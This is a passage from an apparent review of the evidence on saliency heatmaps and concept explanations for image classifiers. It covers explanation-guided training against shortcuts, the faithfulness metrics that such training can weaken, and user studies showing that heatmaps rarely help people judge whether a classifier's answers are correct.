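Here $y^c$ is the output for class $c$, and a positive $S$ means that this output would rise. The researchers report the share of pictures for which $S$ is positive. For the "dog" direction and dog-breed classes, the share was about 70%, while an irrelevant direction should give about 50%. The ResNet-50 seems to use something related to dogs, though the result varied with the layer. If the direction also represents lawns and leads, they may account for some of the effect.

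Other systems build named concepts into the classifier itself. Many use CLIP to score how well a picture matches a phrase, such as a description of a bird's wing, and then pass these scores to a final classifier. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures of the same class in which a part was visible or absent. For birds, the average score was 15.58 with the part and 15.61 without it. For a different class that never has the part, it was 12.73. In 40 to 50% of the comparisons across three collections, the group without the part scored higher. The scores mostly followed the class, so an explanation such as "it has this wing" could just restate the species.

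### Whether networks have human concepts

The best-known evidence that networks form human-like concepts comes from *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017). They marked where each unit in a network was most active and compared those areas with masks for objects, parts, materials and colours. Some units matched things that nobody had labelled during training. In earlier work, for example, one unit in a network trained to classify places responded to table lamps.

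Bau and colleagues also mixed the units of a layer with a random rotation, which a later layer can undo so that the network's answers stay the same. The number of concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so the original matches are unlikely to be ones that any combination of units would produce. But the experiment also shows that a network can give exactly the same answers with far fewer units that match concepts, so accuracy alone is not evidence that a network has such units.

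The standard for a match was low. A unit counted as a detector if its intersection over union with the concept's masks was above 0.04. If the unit and the masks each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. The method marks only the most active 0.5% of places, which limits the overlap with large objects, so the threshold is less lax than it looks. Even so, much of a "lamp" unit's response could be to other things.

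Freiesleben and König think it is a misconception that networks learn human concepts by accident. Some training techniques deliberately spread information over many units. Removing a unit that supposedly represents wings often has little effect on how a network classifies birds. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate and handle many tasks, whereas a classifier has one task and can often solve it with a shortcut. Networks also use features that people don't notice, so a synthetic picture with wing-like shapes doesn't prove that a unit represents wings.

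The last two arguments seem stronger, given the tests on backgrounds and textures. The first two are mainly evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit. If several units carry the same information, removing one will change little, and a concept could be a direction across many units, which is the assumption behind the probes. The argument from communication also applies less well to models such as SigLIP, which learn from captions people wrote. These models did very well on the anagrams, but DINOv2 also did well without captions, so learning from language can't be the whole explanation.

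The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes a more favourable view in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), arguing that the layers of a deep convolutional network carry out a kind of abstraction, turning examples of a category into forms that are increasingly tolerant of irrelevant variation, such as changes in position or pose. On this view, abstraction comes in degrees. A network that recognises a chair from most angles has abstracted further than one that recognises it only from the usual angle, even if neither groups chairs exactly as people do. A network's categories might also be useful and stable without matching any human word. Freiesleben and König doubt that people will ever understand such concepts, which is different from denying that the concepts exist.

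The experiments fit the view that networks learn objects to different degrees better than a plain yes or no. Anagram scores range from near zero to close to human level among networks that all recognise ordinary photographs. Without some limits, though, any useful statistic would count as a slight grasp of a concept. Tests with near misses could set those limits. For example, a network that labels every large object on water a "ship" has learned a broader category than ships.

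In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it don't together show that the model works the way the thing it models works. Accuracy compares the model's outputs with the world, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses the structure of the world. Their argument is about scientific discovery, but it also applies to classifying ships. People know that a ship floats, carries things and can sink, so they can recognise an unfamiliar vessel by what it does. A classifier could label every photograph correctly from visible form alone. That may be enough for sorting photographs, but it would be a mistake to rely on the same classifier to judge whether an unfamiliar structure could go to sea.

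## Training a model to put its heatmap on the object

A developer who finds a classifier's heatmap on the water can try to move it onto the ship with explanation-guided training, which adds a second term to the usual training loss. This term grows as more of the heatmap falls outside the object mask. Developers hope the network will also stop relying on the water.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced the method in *Right for the Right Reasons: Training Differentiable Models by Constraining their Explanations*. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, their loss for one picture is

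$$L=-\sum_k y_k\log p_k+\lambda\sum_{i\notin M}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k\log p_k\Big)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$, $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, and $M$ is the object mask. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises gradients outside the mask, with its weight set by $\lambda$.

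The loss doesn't reward large gradients on the ship, because these may rightly be small when the classifier's confidence is high. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because developers usually pick the setting with the best accuracy on held-out pictures, which may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are about equal. A value ten times too large or too small did little harm, but a much larger $\lambda$ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

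The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network got 55% of the test pictures right, compared with 96% when it was trained and tested on ordinary digits. Penalising the gradients on the squares brought accuracy back to the level reached on ordinary digits. This was an ideal case, since the shortcut was separate from the digit and the researchers knew exactly where it was.

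But a gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the score, so a network can satisfy the penalty and still use the context. Suppose the blueness of the water, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds nothing to the ship score below 0.4 and 3 points above 0.6, with a steep rise in between. A blue sea at 0.8 has a gradient of zero and incurs no penalty, but replacing it with grey tarmac at 0.1 takes 3 points off the ship score. Only pictures with blueness between 0.4 and 0.6 incur a penalty, and training can reduce it by moving the steep rise to a range where there are few pictures.

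### Changing the pictures instead

The developer can also use the same masks to change the training pictures, without using a heatmap. The developer cuts out the ship, puts it on a plain background and trains the network to label that picture "ship" too.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined two terms of this kind with two that act on the heatmap. Dembinsky and colleagues tested all four separately, in these forms:

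| Objective | What it penalises | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Wrong answers when only the object is visible | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x_{\text{object}}),y)$ |
| Uncertainty | Confident answers when the object is missing | $\mathrm{KL}(f(x_{\text{context}}),\text{uniform})$ |
| Invariance | Heatmap values outside the mask | $\sum_{i\notin M}h_i$ |
| Alignment | A mismatch between the heatmap and the mask | $1-\cos(h,M)$ |

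CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and KL measures how far the network's probabilities are from equal across classes. The heatmap $h$ is the absolute values of the gradients, rescaled to a fixed total. The Invariance term is therefore in effect one minus the relevance mass, so training with it directly optimises an object score.

The Alignment term is stricter than the Invariance term. If a ship covers four cells and the whole heatmap is on one of them, the Invariance term is 0, but the cosine is 0.5 and the Alignment term is 0.5. The Alignment term therefore pushes the heatmap to cover all parts of the ship equally, even if the classifier needs only the bow.

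### Clothes with three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues ran the comparison on their pictures of clothes, which are placed at varying sizes, angles and positions on photographic backgrounds. They used three shortcuts, each at strengths of 50%, 80% and 95%. These were the tint described earlier, a coloured square in the top left corner and a type of background. Each collection, including one with no shortcut, had 20,000 training pictures and two test sets of 5,000 pictures each.

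The researchers trained a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tried five values of $\lambda$ for each objective, with five training runs each. They measured accuracy with random shortcuts, reliance on the clothes (using foreground preference), Importance Mass (the share of the heatmap on the clothes) and the heatmap's faithfulness. They repeated the heatmap measurements with six attribution methods.

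| Objective | Average accuracy gain | Reliance on the clothes | Average gain in Importance Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | up to 4.8 points | clearest increase | modest |
| Invariance and Alignment | at most 1.6 points | small and inconsistent | up to 14 points |

Sufficiency helped most with the coloured square and with backgrounds that matched the clothes very often. Keeping only the clothes removes both shortcuts but not a tint, and the gains with a tint were weaker. Uncertainty rarely improved accuracy. When it reduced the network's ability to answer from the shortcut alone, it often also reduced the network's ability to answer from the clothes. No objective helped noticeably when the training data contained no shortcut.

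Importance Mass rose most clearly for plain gradients and two related methods, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) and Integrated Gradients. The gains were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which don't use gradients here. That pattern would fit if training had changed the gradients more than it changed what the network relied on.

The accuracy gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because for the main results the researchers chose the $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on the test pictures with random shortcuts and reported the gain on the same pictures. All the objectives had this advantage, so it is unlikely to explain why Sufficiency did better than the heatmap terms. Higher accuracy with random shortcuts also often came with lower accuracy on pictures that kept the training pattern, where using the shortcut still helps.

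### Why faithfulness can fall

In several cases the network improved but its heatmaps became less faithful. The most striking case was a ResNet18 trained with all four objectives and a coloured square that matched the clothes 95% of the time. Accuracy with random shortcuts rose, the network relied more on the clothes, and more of the heatmap lay on them. But the heatmaps' faithfulness score fell for every attribution method.

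Like ROAD, the score compares two orders of covering the pixels, here in $n$ steps:

$$\mathrm{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after step $i$ when the highest-valued pixels are covered first, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same, but with the lowest-valued pixels covered first. A higher score is better, and the early steps have the most weight.

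Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the heatmap further than it moved the network's behaviour. A made-up example with two regions, the square and a shirt, shows how this lowers the score:

| | Covering the square changes the answer | Covering the shirt changes the answer | Heatmap ranks first | Average $L-M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 10% | square | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
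| After | 55% | 45% | shirt | 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 |

The network now relies much less on the square, which is an improvement, but it still relies on the square slightly more than on the shirt. The new heatmap wrongly ranks the shirt above the square, whereas the earlier heatmap looked bad but was accurate.

The formula can also lower the score even when the heatmap is perfect. Suppose each step covers 5% of the picture and the answer changes only when all the evidence is covered. If the evidence is a square that fits into one step, a perfect heatmap scores 5.51. If the evidence is a shirt that takes up 20% of the picture, the answer doesn't change until the fourth step, and a perfect heatmap scores only 2.93. A network that switches from using the square to using the shirt can therefore lose almost half its score.

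This second effect can't explain all the results. Sufficiency also lowered the score for all six attribution methods when the shortcut was a background that matched the clothes 95% of the time, and a background is larger than a shirt. The vision transformer's scores rose more often than they fell, perhaps because several started lower.

### Chest X-rays

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) had reported a similar mismatch between heatmaps and performance in medical images. The researchers first used synthetic pictures in which the network had to tell one cross from two, with a box in a corner as the shortcut. Networks with more of their heatmap on the crosses also did better on pictures with the shortcut reversed.

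In X-rays this relationship disappeared. One task was to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection of X-rays and 10% from another, and the test set reversed these shares. In the other task, pneumonia, the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. The table gives AUROC and the overlap (IoU) between the mask and the top pixels of Integrated Gradients heatmaps:

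| Training method | Heart: AUROC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Context pixels shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

ActDiff penalises the network when its internal features differ between the full picture and a copy with shuffled context. GradMask is a gradient penalty like the one from 2017, but it uses the difference between the two class scores. For pneumonia, ActDiff gave the largest improvement in AUROC and the worst heatmaps. The network trained on labels alone had an AUROC of 0.20, meaning that it usually ranked healthy patients as more likely to be ill than patients who were ill, because it followed the reversed shortcut.

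When the training data had no such shortcut, several methods made the classifier worse. Shuffling the context lowered the AUROC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50, which is no better than random guessing. GradMask left the AUROC almost unchanged.

The direction of the beam affects the whole X-ray, including the lungs, more like a tint than a coloured square, so no mask can separate this shortcut from the disease. The mask in the heart task was also very rough, a circle that excluded only the edges of the picture. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings using validation pictures with the same reversed pattern as the test set, which a hospital would not normally have. They conclude that heatmaps may be unreliable for diagnosing why a model fails on new data, but they ask for tests in other settings before anyone treats this as settled.

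### Studies that report gains in both

Some researchers have found that heatmap training improves accuracy, but the gain may not come from the masks. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined networks that answer questions about photographs, using a test set in which the common answers differ from those in training. A method that matches gradients to regions people consider important raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. It reached 48.0% with the importance scores inverted, so that irrelevant regions counted most, and 48.1% with random scores. Accuracy on the training questions fell by at least 10 points in each case. The extra training term apparently improved test accuracy just by stopping the networks from memorising common answers.

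The full method of Ying and colleagues passes this test. On questions about rendered scenes, with a similar shift in the answers, it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%, whereas random masks lowered it to 33.3%. Alignment alone reached 41.6%, slightly more than Sufficiency alone at 40.9%, so the heatmap term did at least as well here as changing the pictures. The network's input was a list of detected objects rather than pixels, and the question determined which object mattered. Teaching a network which of several objects to use may be easier than stopping it from using a diffuse background.

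Even here, the heatmap was a poor guide to which training method had worked. The most accurate version's heatmaps agreed less with the human annotations than those of the network trained on labels alone (rank correlation 0.23 versus 0.29). For individual answers, agreement predicted accuracy only if the heatmap was also faithful. Among the most faithful heatmaps, the chance of a right answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement to about 90% at the highest. Among the least faithful, agreement was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

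*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains ordinary image classifiers with a system called ALIGN, in which a second network learns to produce the masks. This network looks for a region that makes the classifier confident when kept and unconfident when removed. The classifier then learns to match its Grad-CAM heatmap to that region. Compared with ordinary training, ALIGN was more accurate on six of eight collections of photographs, and two measures of heatmap faithfulness each improved on seven of the eight.

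The results on shifted data were mixed. When the researchers trained on one of four general photo collections and tested on another, ALIGN beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 combinations. With photographs of wild animals from four camera locations, it did so in 6 of 12.

ALIGN's masks come from a second network, not from people. If water makes the classifier confident, training can favor including the water in the mask, and better agreement between heatmap and mask is then weak evidence that the classifier relies on the object. Hong and colleagues also tried masks from a general segmentation model, but on all four general collections, accuracy was lower with these masks than without any heatmap term. On one of the collections, using each pixel's brightness as the mask gave 86.90% accuracy, almost the same as ALIGN's 86.91%. A comparison with random masks would help show how much of ALIGN's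 gain comes from finding the right region.

Another approach is to calculate the answer directly from the heatmap, so that the two can't be disconnected. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) describes networks that calculate a coefficient for every pixel, multiply it by the pixel's value and add up the results. In a task with simple shapes, training with masks for 25 pictures, 3% of the training set, made the heatmaps much better without reducing accuracy. But the network calculates each coefficient from the whole picture, so water could still determine how large the coefficients on the ship are.

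### Scores that were training targets

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a score can be valid for existing systems but stop being valid once people build systems to raise it, an example of Goodhart's law. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results this way, and point to earlier evidence that heatmaps can change without a proportional change in a model's behaviour. Faithfulness scores have the same weakness. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports near-perfect scores for text classifiers whose predictions and explanations had not changed.

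If nobody has trained a classifier to have a high relevance mass, a high value is at least some evidence that it uses the object. After training with the Invariance term, we would expect a high value whether the network now uses the ship or has only become flat around its training pictures. Changing the training pictures compromises other tests. Sufficiency trains the network on clothes against a plain background, the same kind of picture that Dembinsky and colleagues use to measure foreground preference. Accuracy with random shortcuts is therefore better evidence for Sufficiency than the rise in foreground preference.

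| Used in training | No longer independent evidence | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on gradients outside the mask | Relevance mass of gradient heatmaps and, to a lesser extent, of related methods | Accuracy when the background changes |
| Objects on a plain background | Accuracy on objects with that background | Objects in unrelated real scenes |
| Choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy on shifted pictures | Accuracy on those pictures | New pictures with a different shift |

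## What people conclude from heatmaps

Most people who use heatmaps judge them by eye, without object masks or altered pictures. A doctor may use them to decide whether to accept a classifier's answer, and an engineer to decide whether to release the classifier. In studies of both decisions, most participants could not reliably use heatmaps to tell right answers from wrong ones or sound classifiers from flawed ones.

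### Right and wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. Some studies used ImageNet photographs, and others used photographs of birds, whose species few laypeople can name. The researchers usually hid the class names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a photograph with the Grad-CAM heatmap for the network's answer and judged whether the answer was correct. In another, they saw four heatmaps of one photograph, each for a different class, and tried to pick the correct class. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second.

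| | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heatmap: people accepted the answer | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Four heatmaps: people picked the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |

People accepted wrong answers about birds almost as often as right ones. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of birds. At these rates, an answer that a viewer accepts is right about 81% of the time:

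$$\frac{0.80\times0.724}{0.80\times0.724+0.20\times0.672}\approx0.81$$

The viewer's judgement has therefore added about one percentage point. With the ImageNet rates, the result would be 84%.

The studies had no comparison group without heatmaps, because people who saw neither heatmaps nor class names would have had nothing to judge. Some people may say yes to any question of this kind, so the 67.2% doesn't measure how persuasive the heatmaps were. The small gap between right and wrong answers is better evidence, since a habit of saying yes would raise both figures.

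Participants shown four heatmaps could often tell which class the network had chosen, but not whether that choice was correct. When the network misclassified a bird, they guessed its choice correctly 53.6% of the time but picked the bird's actual class only 26.4% of the time.

Kim, Meister and colleagues scored how well the Grad-CAM heatmaps located objects, using the pointing game, the energy-based pointing game and intersection over union. The correlation between these scores and people's confidence in the answer was near zero.

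### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, asked people to judge a classifier as a whole rather than its individual answers. They analysed responses from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their heatmaps, then estimated what percentage of images in that class a ResNet50 would classify correctly. They also predicted whether it would be right about six more photographs.

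| Method | Average error of the estimate | Wrong predictions about single photographs | Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 3.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 3.19 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 3.27 |

Grad-CAM gave significantly better estimates than the other two methods, but the differences in trust were not statistically significant. People trusted the classifier about as much with Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly change when the network's weights are randomized.

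This study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped, and there is reason to doubt that they did. A standard ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the test photographs were typical, someone who ignored the heatmaps and always predicted that the classifier was right would have been wrong about 24% of the time, less often than any of the three groups. Yet after two practice examples, 96% of participants agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps.

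In the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation groups, people's estimates were more accurate for classes with more of the heatmap inside the object's box. HIVE compared object scores with people's confidence, whereas Kares and colleagues compared them with the accuracy of people's estimates, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. With only 12 classes, a few that were easy to judge could also explain the association with accuracy.

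### The viewer supplies the reason

A heatmap doesn't show which property of the highlighted pixels mattered to the classifier, so viewers have to guess. The obvious guess is the property they would use themselves to recognize the object, such as the shape of a ship's hull. This guess fits the picture so well that viewers can easily mistake it for something the heatmap showed.

The usual way of describing heatmaps encourages people to think that the classifier recognizes objects. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI specialists for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and one of the AI specialists said that a heatmap shows "what the AI is looking at". The phrase suggests recognition because a person who looks at a ship normally also sees that it is a ship.

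One result from HIVE fits this explanation, though the effect is too small to be strong evidence. When participants knew the correct label of an ImageNet photograph, they picked the correct class from four Grad-CAM heatmaps 49.2% of the time, down from 51.2% when they didn't. Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that people who know the label may favour heatmaps that lie neatly on the object.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested heatmaps on viewers who could not rely on recognising a familiar object. The 200 participants saw wavy curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random bumps of similar size. A simulated AI labelled a curve A if it had the peak and B if it had the valley. A heatmap marked a stretch of the curve that overlapped the true location of the peak or valley by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants predicted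 the AI's label for 20 practice curves with feedback, then for 20 test curves without it.

| Overlap with the true location | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern | Described a wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people | 31 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 25 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 33 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% of the test labels right. Less accurate heatmaps clearly made people's predictions worse, although the difference between 100% and 85% heatmap accuracy was inconclusive. Even perfect heatmaps showed where the evidence was without showing what it was, and most people who saw them described a wrong pattern, such as the curve's overall trend. Of that group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among its 23 members who predicted at least 80% of the test labels correctly, only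 12 could describe the rule.

The task was deliberately abstract, and curves are hard to describe, so the results won't carry over directly to photographs. People viewing photographs have more ready-made reasons to choose from, which probably makes them more certain of a wrong one.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

An engineer checking a new classifier usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated this situation by adding a signal to the training pictures of one target class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test a network, they added the same signal to pictures it had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed only if this moved more than 85% of those pictures into the target class, and as sound only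 if it moved fewer than 10%.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal, and others did not. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
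|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (scores for named concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps lowered the flawed classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, while the sound classifier's stayed at 4. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, viewers had become hesitant without rejecting the flawed classifier. Adding a warning to the heatmaps did not change the median. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the flawed classifier below the middle.

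The heatmaps themselves were part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar each one was to an ideal heatmap that marked only the added signal, with 1 being a perfect match. For dogs with an added tag, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 when the network relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. The corresponding scores were 0.66 and 0.53 for X-rays of hands, and 0.49 and 0.48 for X-rays of knees. A viewer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little reason to conclude that the network used it. In the earlier tests with letters and boxes, heatmaps also highlighted objects that the network ignored. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

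*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations contain information about an unknown shortcut, though people often can't perceive it. If so, software that compares many heatmaps might find shortcuts that viewers miss.

### Clinicians

Medical training doesn't reliably protect people from these mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged each examination unaided, then with heatmaps, then with the network's answer and confidence as well. On examinations that showed an injury or disease, the students' accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.7% after they saw the heatmaps, and the qualified radiographers' fell from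 68.4% to 64.5%. After they saw the network's answer, accuracy rose to 59.9% for the students and 84.8% for the qualified radiographers.

The network was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and Rainey and colleagues chose it partly because it was inaccurate. Participants also saw the heatmaps before the network's answer, so they had to guess whether a highlighted area counted as evidence of a fracture or of healthy bone. That may explain some of the harm, and showing the heatmap and answer together might work better. Across all the examinations, heatmaps barely changed participants' average accuracy.

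Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) tested whether heatmaps help when the model has a known bias, in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. Clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, using AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. Predictions from biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did reveal the bias. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the result to argue that developers should put more effort into verifying AI systems than into explaining them.

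The wider evidence that heatmaps raise trust is stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of clinicians using various kinds of explanation. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers, and just two of those found a benefit.

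In one of the more rigorous studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% when shown the AI's answer, and 88.5% when also shown SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for real patients and did not change their diagnoses.

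Clinicians do object when a heatmap looks wrong. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists examined heatmaps for a muscle disease and complained that the highlights were too broad and often in the wrong place. Five of them said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their caution was reasonable, but the attribution method can produce a diffuse heatmap, so their reaction doesn't show that the model was unsound.

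### When heatmaps have exposed a shortcut

The best-known success of heatmaps is in a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues. They examined a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs, and found that some of its heatmaps highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and its answer for a photograph of a car changed to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it.

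Several things made this case easier than the ones in the user studies. The tag was small, legible and separate from the horse, so nobody could mistake it for a feature of horses. The researchers knew the subject well, looked at many heatmaps, and wrote software that groups similar ones, which makes a recurring oddity easier to spot. The heatmaps led them to suspect that the classifier relied on the tag, and they confirmed this by editing the pictures.

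Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME explanations helped people recognize a flawed classifier. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got two wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

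The same students answered both times, so a second look may account for some of the change. The two mistakes had also pointed to snow before the students saw any explanation. Still, the shift is large and shows that heatmaps can help people settle on a suspicion they already have.

Heatmaps can also help people locate things in an image. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes research by Senoner and co-authors in which experts did tasks that included checking factory products for defects. Experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. An inspector can check the highlighted spot for a scratch without knowing why the network highlighted it. It is much harder to check whether a network relied on the shape of a hull.

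*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a similar benefit. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps on lung scans. But they had already read the same scans once without heatmaps, so practice could explain part of the gain.

### Better ways to present them

One proposed remedy is to show heatmaps for several classes, so that viewers notice when the "husky" and "flute" heatmaps look the same. The four-heatmap task in HIVE only modestly supports this. The heatmaps helped people find the correct class when the network was right, but people did little better than guessing when it was wrong, which is when they most need help. Contrastive heatmaps might make the differences clearer, but HIVE did not test them.

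Showing failures as well as successes looks more promising, because a mistake can distinguish between two accounts of how the classifier works that both fit every correct answer. The misclassified husky in snow did this for Ribeiro's students. One example is probably not enough, because all HIVE participants saw one correct and one incorrect prediction with explanations before starting and still accepted most of the wrong answers. Neither study compared people who saw failures with people who did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

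A related approach makes viewers consider explanations for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of this approach with 10 clinicians, whose accuracy improved and whose trust matched the AI's reliability more closely. In another study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of heatmaps, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These were the two studies in the review that found a safety benefit, but both were small. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people often followed wrong AI suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think.

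Viewers could also predict the classifier's answer on altered pictures. Someone who thinks that a classifier recognises ships by the hull should expect it to label the picture "ship" even when a car park replaces the sea. If the label is "lorry", the viewer learns that the reason was wrong. Some indirect evidence supports this idea. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, but that study used tabular data rather than photographs. The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes an experiment with 118 people, mostly without medical expertise, that compared heatmaps with medical images altered to change the model's answer. The altered images scored higher for understanding, satisfaction and trust, though higher trust is useful only if the model is trustworthy.

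In the experiment with curves, the closest direct test, 28 of 51 people still got fewer than 80% of the test labels right after 20 rounds of prediction with feedback and perfect heatmaps. Making predictions can therefore reveal that a viewer has misunderstood a classifier, but practice alone may not correct the misunderstanding.
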